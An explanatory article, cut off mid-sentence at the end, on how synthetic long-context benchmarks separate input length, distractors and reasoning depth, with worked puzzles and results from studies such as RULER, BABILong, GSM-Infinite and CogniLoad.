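# Synthetic tasks for studying how language models handle long contexts

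## What a controlled long-context task is

Language models can now accept very long inputs, such as a contract with all its annexes, a year of email or the source code of a whole application. A controlled long-context task is an artificial test of how well a model handles inputs of that length. A program generates the test, so the designer can set the input's length, the amount of misleading material and the amount of reasoning the answer requires, and can change one of these while holding the others fixed. Researchers use these tasks because it is usually hard to tell why a model failed on a real document.

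### Tokens and the context window

Models handle text in tokens, which may be single characters, parts of words, whole words or punctuation marks. For English, OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, per token. The exact count depends on the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens. Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) used the Llama 3 tokenizer to measure input length in *LEAPS*, a collection of twelve long-context datasets. Inputs of 512,000 tokens by that count often came to more than 600,000 for the commercial models they tested.

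The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can work with in one request, including both the input and the model's reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a window of one million tokens for most of the company's current models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input may fill at most 922,000, or about 690,000 English words. Context length is the number of tokens in one particular input.

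A model that accepts 900,000 tokens may still use them badly. Anthropic tells customers that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, an effect called context rot. How well a model uses a long input depends heavily on the question. Yen and colleagues gave several commercial models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, inputs of 512,000 tokens. The models scored close to the ceiling on recall tasks, which ask for a fact stated somewhere in the input. They did far worse on state tracking, where the answer is the end result of a long series of changes. One of these tasks is a shell game in which balls sit under cups, the cups swap places repeatedly, and the model must give the final positions. Each swap is trivial, and a patient person with a pencil would get everything right. On this task and two like it, the models often did no better than a naive guess, and sometimes worse.

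Those scores will become outdated, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer flagship models. Yen and colleagues also ran only 50 samples per dataset and told the models not to solve the tracking tasks by writing code. But the inputs were equally long in both cases, so length alone cannot explain the contrast.

### The needle in a haystack

The best-known early attempt to measure the gap used a much simpler task, finding one sentence in a long text. In *Needle In A Haystack*, Kamradt (2023) inserted an unrelated sentence, the "needle", into a "haystack" of essays by Paul Graham, an investor who writes about startups. The needle was a claim that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day. Kamradt gave a model this text, asked it for the most fun thing to do in San Francisco, and had a second model grade the answer. He repeated the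 test with the needle at different depths and with different amounts of essay text.

Kamradt's slides, *LLM Context Length Testing*, show the resulting grids. Kamradt tested GPT-4 at 15 lengths, from 1,000 to 128,000 tokens, and 15 depths, and Claude 2.1 at 35 lengths, up to 200,000 tokens, and 35 depths. GPT-4's recall began to decline on long inputs when the needle was between 10% and 50% of the way down. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4 Turbo's best new feature doesn't work very well*, this decline began above 73,000 tokens, but the model found a needle at the very top at every length. Claude 2.1's accuracy fell progressively as the input grew.

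Both models are obsolete and the needle test no longer separates strong models from one another, but its design and the argument over what its scores meant are still worth knowing. Anthropic's *Long context prompting for Claude 2.1* describes rerunning the test with the same essays, needle and lengths, but with one sentence added to the start of the model's reply: "Here is the most relevant sentence in the context:". The score rose from 27% to 98%. Anthropic attributed the low score to training that had made the model reluctant to answer from a sentence that looked out of place. As evidence, the company asked about a sentence that belonged to one of Graham's essays, and the model answered correctly wherever that essay stood in the input. Anthropic had an interest in this explanation, but a 71-point jump is hard to explain if the model could not locate the sentence at all.

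Even the simplest test, with a known fact at a known position, gave a low score that many people interpreted as forgetting but that was at least partly due to something else. Low scores on real tasks are harder to explain because those tasks are far less controlled.

### A missed bug

Suppose a programmer gives a model the 400,000-token codebase of an online shop and asks why some customers are charged twice. The model's answer identifies a harmless function as the cause, but the fault is in a retry routine that resends a payment after a timeout without checking whether the first attempt went through.

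Any one of three things might have caused the model to miss the bug. The input was long, and the model may make poor use of anything that far into its window. The shop also has a dozen other retry routines, for tasks such as emails and stock updates, which look almost the same and are correct. And the bug was hard to find, because the model had to connect the routine with a time limit set in another file. The programmer's next step depends on the cause. Splitting the code into pieces helps if length was the problem, but not if the model cannot work out the bug from the two relevant files alone.

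In *Evaluating Long Context (Reasoning) Ability*, nrehiew suggests imagining only the relevant parts in a fresh context window and asking how well the model would do on them. If it still misses the double payment, the bug was too hard for it at any length. If it now succeeds, the programmer still can't tell whether the length or the look-alike routines caused the failure, because cutting the code down removed both. Separating the two takes one version of the shop's code that is just as long but has no look-alikes, and another that is short but keeps them. Real codebases don't come in such versions, but a designer who generates the input with a program can produce hundreds of them.

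### The parts of a task

The following sample is a complete long-context task in miniature. A real one would run to thousands of lines.

```
1  The ferry office opens at seven and closes after the last boat.
2  Crate 14 is in the same room as crate 9.
3  Crate 41 is in the same room as crate 6.
4  Rain fell on the coast for most of the week.
5  Crate 9 is in the same room as crate 22.
6  Crate 6 is in the cold store.
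7  Crate 22 is in the east loft.
```

Which room holds crate 14?
```

The **evidence**, which papers often call the needle, is the text the model needs to answer the question, here lines 2, 5 and 7. Lines 1 and 4 are **neutral filler**, which adds length but is irrelevant to the question. Lines 3 and 6 are **distractors**, which resemble the evidence but aren't needed for the answer. Distractors are harder to rule out than filler because the model has to keep track of which crates matter to discard crate 41, while the ferry office is clearly unrelated.

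**Reasoning depth** is the number of dependent steps that lead from the evidence to the answer. The sample has a depth of three: crate 14 leads to crate 9, crate 9 leads to crate 22, and crate 22 is in the loft. The steps are dependent because line 7 looks no more important than line 6 until the earlier links are known.

The **generator** is the program that writes the sample. Here it would choose three crates and a room at random, write the evidence and similar lines about other crates, add filler until the input reached the target number of tokens, and shuffle the lines. The **ground truth** is the correct answer, "the east loft". The generator chose the room before writing any text, so no human has to work out the answer.

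Each setting can now be changed separately. Adding more lines like line 4 lengthens the input without changing the puzzle. Replacing line 4 with another statement about crates adds a distractor and keeps the length almost the same. Adding another crate between crate 22 and the loft raises the depth to four, and the generator can remove a few words of filler to offset the added length.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026), for example, combines a pool of distractor facts with a set of needles, builds a new haystack for every trial and records where the evidence lies. At about 2,000 tokens, every frontier model in the study gave both the right answer and the right evidence in at least 98% of 100 trials. If a model fails on the same needles in a much longer input, the designer can therefore rule out an ambiguous question as the cause.

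### From retrieval to separate settings

In 2024 three groups set out to repair the needle test, and each saw a different fault in it.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) extends the needle-in-a-haystack test, which Hsieh and colleagues thought measured only a superficial form of understanding. They added more needles of the same form, so that a text might give one magic number for "long-context" and another for "large-model" and ask for only one of them. In the hardest version, such sentences filled the whole haystack. They also wrote a task with several steps. One line sets a variable to 12345, a later line sets a second variable equal to the first, a third copies the second, and the model must name every variable that holds the value. The designer can make the task harder by lengthening the chain or adding other chains. Hsieh and colleagues also measured the gap between claimed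 and usable context length. They used the score of a small model, Llama2-7B, at 4,000 tokens as a threshold and recorded the longest input at which each model still reached it. Of 17 models that all claimed at least 32,000 tokens, only about half reached the threshold at that length. The threshold was chosen for convenience, and a different one would have given different lengths, but the idea of an "effective" context length caught on.

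Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024), in *BABILong*, criticized the standard needle-in-a-haystack test because new models kept getting perfect scores, the needle was the same every time, and another model did the grading. They instead took simple facts from an older set of reasoning puzzles, such as "Mary traveled to the office", and scattered them between the sentences of real books. Each question needed one, two, three or more of these facts. Much of the difficulty remained when they ran the puzzles with no book text. The median accuracy of the models of the time was then 99% for questions that needed one fact, 64% for two and 38% for three.

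In BABILong, the number of supporting facts still varied together with the total number of facts. Questions with one supporting fact came with 2 to 10 facts in all, and those with three came with 4 to 320. A drop in performance from the first group to the second could reflect the extra reasoning or the extra irrelevant facts.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue in *NeedleBench* that a task with enough irrelevant filler lets a model succeed by picking out a few key points and ignoring everything else, which poorly imitates work such as reading a legal case, where any detail may matter. One part of NeedleBench therefore has no filler. It consists of 2 to 512 invented family relationships, and the model can't skim them because it must follow them all to name, for example, the eldest ancestor. But each added relationship increases both length and reasoning depth, so one can't tell from a falling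 score which was responsible.

Other designers made the evidence harder to spot by its appearance. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes MRCR, a test in which the model is given a long conversation where the user makes the same request several times, and must reproduce one particular reply. That reply does not stand out from the rest of the conversation the way the sentence about a sandwich in Dolores Park stood out from essays on startups.

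More recent work tries to vary one setting at a time. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) lengthened the input while keeping conditions deliberately minimal, and performance still fell, often unevenly. Their employer, Chroma, builds retrieval tools, which offer an alternative to filling the context window. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) fixes the length at 128,000 tokens and varies the share of hard distractors. CogniLoad, a logic puzzle, has separate settings for length, distractors and difficulty.

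Of these studies, *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (Jain and Velingker, 2026) varies the most features. In one of its tasks, the model receives about 128,000 tokens of random eight-letter strings and must find five neighbouring strings in alphabetical order. The paper then changes one or two features of this task at a time. One version adds eight decoys, which are sequences in alphabetical order except for one swapped pair. Another groups those decoys in one place, and another uses shorter strings, so that the same number of tokens contains more strings to search.

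Jain and Velingker's neatest comparison changes only the question. In a related task, the model searches a list for a run of words that meets a few spelling conditions, and the list contains exactly one. They asked some models for any such run and then for all such runs, so the correct answer was the same both times. Most models lost a good deal of accuracy on the second wording, presumably because "all" requires them to rule out the rest of the list, but Claude Opus 4.6 improved sharply. In most runs the models could output at most 16,000 tokens, which may have cut some of that checking short.

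## Choosing the variables and keeping them independent

The family puzzles in NeedleBench could not get longer without also requiring deeper reasoning, and BABILong's harder questions came with more irrelevant facts. Length, distractors and reasoning depth are arithmetically linked in any generated input, so neither problem was simply due to carelessness. A designer has to deal with this link before writing the generator.

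### The length equation

Suppose an input contains k evidence statements and m distractors, each e tokens long, plus f tokens of neutral filler. Its length in tokens is

L = (k + m)e + f

The equation omits the question and the instructions because they add the same few tokens to every input. In a chain puzzle like the one about the crates, where every step uses one statement, k is also the reasoning depth.

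Now take away the filler. With f = 0, the input holds L/e statements in all. Let d be the distractor density, here the share of all statements that are distractors. The rest are evidence, so

k = (1 − d)L/e

For a given statement length, input length and distractor density determine the amount of evidence. With 20-token statements and a distractor density of 90%, an 8,000-token input holds 400 statements, of which 40 are evidence. Doubling the input to 16,000 tokens at the same density doubles the evidence to 80 statements, which also doubles the reasoning depth. Keeping the evidence at 40 statements instead raises the density to 95%. Holding both density and evidence constant as the input grows requires longer statements.

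Filler solves this because it takes up tokens without being evidence or a distractor. The designer chooses L, k and m, and the generator computes f = L − (k + m)e. The statements must fit within L, so f cannot be negative. With e = 20, k = 8 and m = 40, the 48 statements take 960 tokens, which leaves 7,040 tokens of filler in an 8,000-token input. These values of k and m require an input of at least 960 tokens, and an 8,000-token input with k = 8 has room for at most 392 distractors. This method assumes that filler is harmless.

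The equation also uses the same e for evidence and distractors. If one kind of distractor is wordier than another, replacing one with the other also changes the input length. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) avoids this by padding every record to the same length. It compares four kinds of distractor in inputs of 300 records, about 20,000 tokens. Accuracy still differed between the kinds and fell furthest for distractors in the same format as the evidence, so length cannot explain the difference.

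Deliberately changing e can have a very large effect. In Jain and Velingker's alphabetical search, GPT-5.4 succeeded 92% of the time on a 128,000-token list of about 26,000 strings, but 10% of the time on a list with the same number of tokens and 60,000 shorter strings. Reporting only the token count would make these two inputs look the same size.

### Constant count or constant density

Suppose the designer now lengthens the example from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens and keeps k at 8. What should happen to the 40 distractors?

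A context of 8,000 tokens with 40 distractors has 5 distractors per 1,000 tokens. Keeping that density at 32,000 tokens takes 160 distractors, and the filler grows to 28,640 tokens. Keeping the count at 40 instead cuts the density to 1.25 per 1,000 tokens, and the filler grows to 31,040 tokens. The designer's definition of density matters here, because filler is not counted as a statement. If density is the share of all statements that are distractors, keeping the count at 40 leaves it at 83% (40 of 48) at either length.

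Keeping the number of distractors constant helps isolate the effect of length, because the model faces the same puzzle and the same 40 distractors with more irrelevant text around them. Keeping their density constant is better for estimating how a model will cope as real material grows, since a codebase four times the size probably has about four times as many retry routines. But a falling score at constant density does not show that length caused the drop, because the number of distractors increases with length.

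The remaining option is to fix the length and vary the number of distractors, which measures the effect of distractors alone. *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) does this with one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, and reports a strong negative correlation between distractor density and performance.

In *More Documents, Same Length*, Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) did much the same with real text. Each question came with 20 Wikipedia paragraphs, two to four of which held the answer. They cut the paragraphs to 15, 10, 8 and finally just the supporting ones, each time lengthening those that remained with neighbouring text from the same Wikipedia pages. This kept the token count the same and the evidence in roughly the same position. Most of the 2024 models they tested scored 5% to 10% better with fewer documents, though Qwen2 hardly changed. The added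 text came from pages on related topics and was not neutral filler, which if anything makes the improvement stronger evidence that the number of documents matters.

The best evidence for separating the effects of distractor density and count comes from *The First Drop of Ink*. In one experiment, it shortened inputs from 131,000 to 27,000 tokens while keeping hard distractors (on-topic but useless passages) at a constant 20%, 50% or 80% of the text. Accuracy rose as the inputs got shorter and was nearly the same at all three shares. The paper attributes the gain to length. The number of distractors also fell by about four-fifths, but this probably explains little of the gain, because at any given length the 80% inputs held four times as many hard distractors as the 20% inputs and scored about the same.

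This holds only once distractors are common. In the paper's main experiment, at a fixed 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct suffered 58% of its total performance loss on one dataset within the first 10% of hard distractors. If every distractor did equal damage, the figure would be 10%. Ten percent of such an input is roughly 100 passages, so an input with a low density of distractors can still contain many of them. The shortening experiment used two small models from 2024, and stronger models may reach the plateau later or never.

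### Questions that name a target

The equation counts statements but not the work needed to answer the question, which can differ greatly between two questions about the same input.

"Which room holds crate 14?" is a named-target question. The model must locate crate 14 and follow a chain of three steps, however long the input is. "Do any two lines put the same crate in different rooms?" is a find-any question. It names no crate, so the model has to check them all. Comparing every pair of statements would take 1,128 comparisons for the 48 statements in the example and 14,028 for the 168 statements in its constant-density version at 32,000 tokens. Keeping a running list of crates would take only one pass, but the pass and the list would still grow with the input.

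When a find-any question asks the model to look for a contradiction, the required work grows with the length of the text, even if the designer holds the evidence at k = 8 and keeps the number of distractors constant. The contradiction could be anywhere, so the model has to check the added text even if it is all filler.

*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) uses the word "scope" for the amount of information a task needs, and separates it from how hard that information is to find. In a named-target task the scope stays put as the input grows. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, sort tasks by how the scope grows with length. They gave GPT-5 tasks of each type:

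- In a single-needle task, the scope is constant. GPT-5 held up well as the input grew.
- OOLONG asks the model to classify nearly every entry in a list and then combine the labels, so the work grows in proportion to length. GPT-5 scored 44% at 131,000 tokens.
- OOLONG-Pairs asks about pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the length. GPT-5 scored 0.1% at only 32,000 tokens.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the input outside the model's context window and let the model write code that ran other model calls on pieces of it. The score on OOLONG-Pairs rose as high as 76%. The model no longer had to do thousands of comparisons in one go, though the text was just as hard to understand.

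Named-target questions have the reverse problem, because a model that can search may never need to read most of the input. *You don't need long context* (2026) tested models that read long inputs selectively, and they matched or beat the baseline on almost every long-input benchmark. On LongBench v2, a set of questions about long real documents, document length varied by orders of magnitude, but the amount of text in the model's working conversation stayed roughly constant for most tasks. A long named-target task therefore mostly tests search when tools are allowed.

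Rewording a question is the cleanest way to vary the work a model must do, because the input and the correct answer both stay the same. When Jain and Velingker changed "any" to "all" in their spelling task, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 93% to 59%, while GPT-5.4's fell only from 95% to 93%. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to improve from 87% to 99%, but every answer it lost on the "any" wording was a refusal, so the 87% understated its ability.

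The alphabetical version of the task shows more clearly how much search lowers accuracy. Opus 4.6 succeeded 97% of the time when asked to locate the five-string run, but 23% of the time when asked for the longest alphabetical run, which was the same five strings. GPT-5.4 succeeded 62% and 12% of the time. Raising the output limit above 16,000 tokens helped GPT-5.4 a great deal on the longest-run question, but its score remained lower than on the easier one.

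### Expanding a short problem

One of the two main ways designers produce items is to take an existing short problem and spread it through a long text.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LongReason*, began with short multiple-choice questions that human annotators had collected from the internet. They used GPT-4o to split each question into a background story and a final question, keeping a name or event in the final question to show which story it referred to. The model then turned each fact in the story into a separate passage and checked that the meaning had not changed. They scattered these passages among irrelevant ones, which GPT-4o had rewritten so that their style would not distinguish them. The resulting 794 questions each need at least two reasoning steps, and about four and a half on average, at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Building the dataset cost less than $200.

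The main advantage of this method is that every long question has a matching short version. The table gives the accuracy of three of the 21 models on each version. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Model (all from 2024) | Original question | Facts split into passages | 8,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4% | 84.1% | 77.8% | 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 90.4% | 85.6% | 77.3% | 73.4% |
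| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 74.3% | 68.2% | 48.3% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro lost about 12 points between the original question and the 128,000-token version, but length does not explain the whole loss. Half of it appeared when the facts were moved into separate passages, before any irrelevant text was added, and the other half appeared by 8,000 tokens. Increasing the length from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens made no difference. Bad rewriting explains few of the losses from the split. Ling and colleagues examined 20 questions that Gemini got right in the original and wrong after the split, and found that the expansion had introduced errors or ambiguity in only three.

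LongReason is a constant-count design that fixes k in the length equation, adds no deliberate distractors and lets f grow. Its weakness is that the source question determines k, so the designer can sort questions by depth but cannot increase a question's depth. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their questions need only a few steps and that none requires the whole input.

### Generating from a graph

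The other method starts from a formal structure and writes the text last. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GSM-∞* (GSM-Infinite), generate school arithmetic problems from graphs. Each node is a quantity, and each arrow runs from a quantity to another that depends on it. A small problem of this type, with two lines of noise at the end, might read:

```
Warehouse A holds 6 lamps.
Warehouse B holds twice as many lamps as warehouse A.
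Warehouse C holds 5 more lamps than warehouse B.
Warehouse D holds 3 more lamps than warehouse A.
Warehouse E holds twice as many lamps as warehouse B.
```

The question is how many lamps warehouse C holds, and the answer, 17, takes two operations to compute. Warehouses D and E are extra nodes that add noise. The arrows run from the core of the problem to D and E, so nothing about them can change the answer. They look relevant because their descriptions mention A and B.

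The generator counts the operations needed to compute the queried quantity and keeps only problems with the required number. This number, the problem's depth, has no upper limit. Templates then turn each problem's graph into sentences about zoos, schools or film festivals.

Zhou and colleagues scored each model by adding up its accuracy over increasing numbers of operations until it fell below 5%, so a higher score means the model can handle problems with more operations. In most cases, accuracy started nearly perfect, then fell steeply to near zero in an S-shaped curve. Adding noise changed the rankings. Without noise, DeepSeek-V3 scored 3,606 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 2,842. With noise filling the input to 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek-V3 scored 314 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 813, so choosing between them by their noise-free scores would have led to the wrong model for long inputs.

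These models are also old, but the benchmark is still somewhat useful. In *Probing How Scalable Table Data Enhances General Long-Context Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on 500 GSM-Infinite problems and reported scores of 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, 47% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 12% for Qwen3-32B. A designer using it for today's best models would probably want deeper problems.

The noise in GSM-Infinite is also hard to filter out. A retrieval system could not separate the necessary sentences from the others. On RULER's variable-tracking task at about 8,000 tokens, by contrast, Llama 3.1 70B scored 98.4% when the retrieval system passed it only 2,048 tokens, compared with 100% with the full text.

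However, GSM-Infinite lengthens its problems with distractors and uses no neutral filler, so f is zero in the length equation. Going from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens at a given depth therefore roughly quadruples the distractors, and the decline in scores combines the effects of length and the number of distractors. The lower limit on length applies here too because, as Zhou and colleagues note, a problem with very many operations needs a longer context to state it.

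Difficulty depends on the direction of reasoning as well as its depth. Some of the problems make the model work backwards from a total to one of its parts. At medium difficulty, 17 of 18 models did worse on these than on forward problems.

### Variables outside the equation

Jain and Velingker's PredicateLongBench includes several settings that the length equation leaves out, such as whether a condition concerns a single word or a relation between neighbouring words, and how the list is arranged. In the synthetic version, which uses random strings, the generator plants one alphabetical run and breaks up any other that arises by chance. Opus 4.6's score fell from 97% to 1% when the generator scattered the eight near-sorted decoys through the list, but was 98% when it placed all eight near the target. Every quantity in the length equation was essentially the same in both cases.

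The natural-word version takes its word lists from real documents, and the target is the longest alphabetical run already in the document. Without decoys, this version was harder. Opus 4.6 scored 61%, against 97% on random strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 6%, against 43%. These scores are not directly comparable, because the documents were up to 365,000 tokens long and the runs were six to ten words long.

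Scattered decoys lowered scores much less here. Opus fell only to 49%, and GPT-5.4 stayed at 36%. Jain and Velingker suggest that natural words give the model a signal that random strings lack. That signal probably arises because a decoy made of randomly drawn words does not read like a sentence, so it stands out from the surrounding document. This would also explain why decoys placed near the target raised Opus to 93%, far above its score with no decoys, since they may have helped the model locate the target.

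### A small grid

A factorial design, such as that of *CogniLoad* (2025), tests every combination of the chosen settings because settings can interact. *MUDDLE* (2026) compares on-topic documents with random ones of matched length. The on-topic documents hurt gpt-5-mini's performance more at both context sizes, especially the larger one, although the effect was small. An experiment that varied the documents only in short inputs would have underestimated the effect.

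An example design has two lengths, three distractor counts and three depths (k = 2, 4 and 8), with statements of 20 tokens. The table gives the filler and the density per 1,000 tokens for the cells with k = 8.

| Length | 0 distractors | 40 distractors | 160 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 7,840 filler, density 0 | 7,040 filler, density 5 | 4,640 filler, density 20 |
| 32,000 tokens | 31,840 filler, density 0 | 31,040 filler, density 1.25 | 28,640 filler, density 5 |

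These counts allow two comparisons from the same runs. Reading down the middle column keeps the number of distractors constant, while comparing 40 distractors at 8,000 tokens with 160 at 32,000 keeps their density constant. Performance fell early in *The First Drop of Ink* as distractors were added, so a column with 5 or 10 distractors would be a sensible addition.

Testing one model on 100 items in each of the grid's 18 cells takes 1,800 runs and 36 million tokens of input. With 100 items, chance alone can move a score near 50% by about 10 points in either direction, so only large differences will be detectable. Halving that margin takes four times as many items, or 7,200 runs and 144 million tokens.

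Length is the most expensive variable. Adding a third length of 128,000 tokens to the 100-item grid adds only 900 runs but 115 million tokens, more than three times what the rest of the grid uses. Zhang and colleagues paid an average of 14 cents per question for GPT-5 at about that length, and at that price the added runs would cost around $126 per model. Adding a find-any version of every question would double the total cost, and probably more than double it for a model whose reasoning is billed.

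## CogniLoad: length, distractors and difficulty varied in one puzzle

*CogniLoad*, from two Norwegian universities, generates logic puzzles with separate settings for length, share of distractors and difficulty. It tests 22 reasoning models on every combination of these settings, a full factorial design, despite the many runs this requires. The name comes from cognitive load theory, a psychological theory that separates the difficulty of a problem from the burden added by how it is presented. The puzzles don't depend on that theory applying to language models.

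### What the generator writes

A puzzle opens with a few people and their attributes, such as what they are wearing, where they are and what they last ate. Each of the numbered statements that follow changes something about everyone with certain attributes. For example, everyone in a red hat might move to the pier. The puzzle ends with a question about one attribute of one named person after all the changes.

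CogniLoad calls its evidence statements needles and its distractors hay. A needle changes the person in the question, and sometimes other people too. Hay changes only other people. The generator works as follows:

1. It takes three settings: the number of statements N, the needle share ρ (rho), which is the percentage of statements that are needles, and the difficulty d.
2. It creates d people (at least two) and d categories of attribute, each with d + 1 possible values (at least three).
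3. It gives everyone a starting value in each category and picks the person to ask about.
4. For each statement, it draws the number of conditions and the number of changes at random, each between 1 and d, and applies the changes to its own record of everyone's state.
5. After N statements it writes the question and reads the ground truth from that record.

These labels are only right if the generator checks each statement before accepting it. A needle's conditions must fit the queried person at that moment, and a hay statement's conditions must not. The generator must also avoid some changes. At d = 1, a puzzle has two people and one category, such as hats. If both people ever wear the same hat, no later description can fit only one of them, so the generator can't write any more hay.

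Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CogniLoad Logic Puzzles* prints a complete puzzle with 20 statements, five people and a needle share of 50%. By statement 13, two minor characters, Dennis and Paula, match in all five attributes. No later statement can separate them, so the puzzle effectively has four people from then on.

### A five-statement puzzle

The puzzle below follows the same pattern with d = 3.

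```
Nora is wearing a red hat, is at the farm and last ate pizza.
Omar is wearing a blue hat, is at the pier and last ate a taco.
Ruth is wearing a green hat, is at the museum and last ate a banana.
1. The people wearing a red hat move to the pier.
2. The people at the pier who are wearing a blue hat eat toast.
3. The people at the pier who last ate pizza put on a green hat.
4. The people at the museum who are wearing a green hat eat a taco.
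5. The people wearing a green hat eat a banana.
What did Nora most recently eat?
```

| Statement | Who changes | Nora afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | | red hat, farm, pizza |
| 1 | Nora | red hat, pier, pizza |
| 2 | Omar | no change |
| 3 | Nora | green hat, pier, pizza |
| 4 | Ruth | no change |
| 5 | Nora and Ruth | green hat, pier, banana |

The answer is a banana. Statements 1, 3 and 5 are needles, so the needle share is 60%.

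An early mistake usually makes everything after it wrong. A solver who misses statement 1 leaves Nora at the farm, so statements 3 and 5 no longer apply to her and the answer comes out as pizza. But a solver who wrongly applies statement 4 to Nora still gets the right answer, because statement 5 replaces the taco from statement 4 with a banana.

The solver only needs to track Nora's three attributes and compare each statement with them, without following Omar or Ruth. Each line of hay therefore requires one comparison, and each needle requires a comparison and an update. In the crate puzzle a solver could search for "crate 14", but here the statements contain no names, so the solver must check every line and the work grows with the input, even though the question names Nora.

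The reasoning depth is also slightly lower than the number of needles. In Hugging Face's example, the question is what Carl last ate, and ten statements change something about him. Statement 16 gives the answer, sushi, and depends on a chain of statements 14, 10, 8, 4, 3 and 2, which makes seven dependent steps. The other three needles change his clothes, location or music without affecting the answer.

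### Length and difficulty across 140 settings

The grid has five difficulties (1, 3, 5, 7 and 10), four lengths (20, 50, 100 and 250 statements) and seven needle shares (5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 95%), which makes 140 settings. Thirteen open-weight models attempted 100 puzzles per setting, or 14,000 each. Eight proprietary models and DeepSeek-R1-0528 attempted 10 per setting, or 1,400 each. The newest of the 22 models is GPT-5, from August 2025, and their makers have since replaced them.

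The table shows accuracy by number of statements for six of them, averaged over all difficulties and needle shares.

| Model | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% |
| o3 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 37% | 24% | 21% | 21% |

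Only GPT-5 and o3 stayed above 50% at 250 statements. Most models had their steepest fall much earlier, between 20 and 50 statements.

The bottom row stops falling because its scores are already close to chance. With d + 1 possible answers, guessing scores 33% at d = 1 and about 10% at d = 10, or nearly 20% on average across the grid. Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored little better than that from 100 statements on. A flat curve near 20% is therefore no evidence that a model copes with length.

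Accuracy also fell steadily with difficulty for almost every model. Twelve of the 22 were below 50% by d = 5. GPT-5 fell from 100% at d = 1 to 82% at d = 10.

### Running out of room

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 21% at 250 statements mostly reflects a token cap. CogniLoad limited the prompt and the model's output together to 32,768 tokens and marked any reply that reached the cap as wrong. Gemini reached it on 268 of its 350 puzzles, gave a wrong answer on 10 and solved the remaining 72. Of the puzzles it finished, it got 88% right, compared with 84% for GPT-5. That comparison is biased toward Gemini, since the puzzles that fitted under the cap were probably the easier ones, but the 21% is still a poor measure of how well it tracks changes. DeepSeek-R1's 27% reflects its ability much better, since it gave 240 wrong answers and reached the cap only 16 times.

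By a rough estimate, the cap left little room for reasoning. Statements in Hugging Face's example, at d = 5, average about 37 words, so 250 of them take about 12,000 tokens and leave about 80 tokens of reasoning per statement. At d = 10 the statements are longer, and only around 50 tokens remain for each, fewer than a model would need to copy the statement out. A model could therefore finish only by reasoning tersely.

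Newer experiments have had the same problem. Yen and colleagues gave thinking models, which write out their reasoning before answering, 16,000 extra tokens for that reasoning and told them to stay within the budget. The models often used up the tokens without making much progress, and many scored below the base models they were trained from. Yen and colleagues also attribute the low scores to a tendency to oversimplify the task, so a larger budget might not have closed the gap.

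Overflow is a confound in any test where the reasoning grows with the input, because a fixed output limit gets stricter as the input gets longer. Test designers can raise the limit in proportion to the number of statements, but should count overflows separately from wrong answers either way.

### The U-shaped response to needle share

Most of the models did worst at a needle share between 25% and 50% and better at both ends, although one would expect a model to do better as the share of distractors falls. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored 38% at the lowest needle share and 53% at the highest. Others recovered only partly or not at all as the needle share rose, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus fell from 59% to 45%.

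For the strongest models, the right-hand side of the U is doubtful. GPT-5 scored 97% at the low end of needle share, 89% in the middle and 91% at the high end. It was tested on only 200 puzzles at each share, so the two-point rise is well within chance, though the eight-point drop is not. o3 fell from 93% to 89% and then to 88%, with no recovery at the high end.

The designers explain that raising the needle share has two competing effects, and the arithmetic supports this. At N = 100, moving the needle share from 5% to 95% cuts the hay from 95 statements to 5, but raises the number of updates to track from 5 to 95. CogniLoad has no filler, so by the length equation less distraction at a given N always comes with a longer chain. The abstract of *CogniLoad* describes its settings as "independently tunable", and a program can change any one of them without changing the other two, but their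 effects on the model's task are not independent.

Part of the recovery at high needle shares may come from a shortcut. If the generator scatters needles and hay at random, then when 95% of statements are needles, the last statement to change anyone's food will be a needle about 95% of the time. A solver could then ignore every condition, report the last food mentioned and score about 95%, which is more than GPT-5 scored at that needle share. In Hugging Face's example, where the needle share is 50%, the same rule gives "taco", which is wrong. Most models scored far below 95% at high needle shares, so they can't have been using this rule consistently. But a model that failed to track the changes and fell back on the latest value would improve as the needle share rose, which is the pattern in many of the curves.

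Needles also repeat information. Statement 4 of the example lists all five of Carl's attributes as its conditions, so a model that has lost track of them can recover them there if it assumes the statement is about Carl. That assumption is safe when nearly every statement is a needle, but not when half are hay.

### A 50% threshold from logistic regression

To summarise each model in a few numbers, the designers fitted a logistic regression to its results. A straight line fitted directly to accuracy would eventually go above 100% or below zero. Logistic regression fits the line to the log-odds instead, which is the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Log-odds of 0 mean 50% accuracy, 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%. For GPT-5 the fitted equation is

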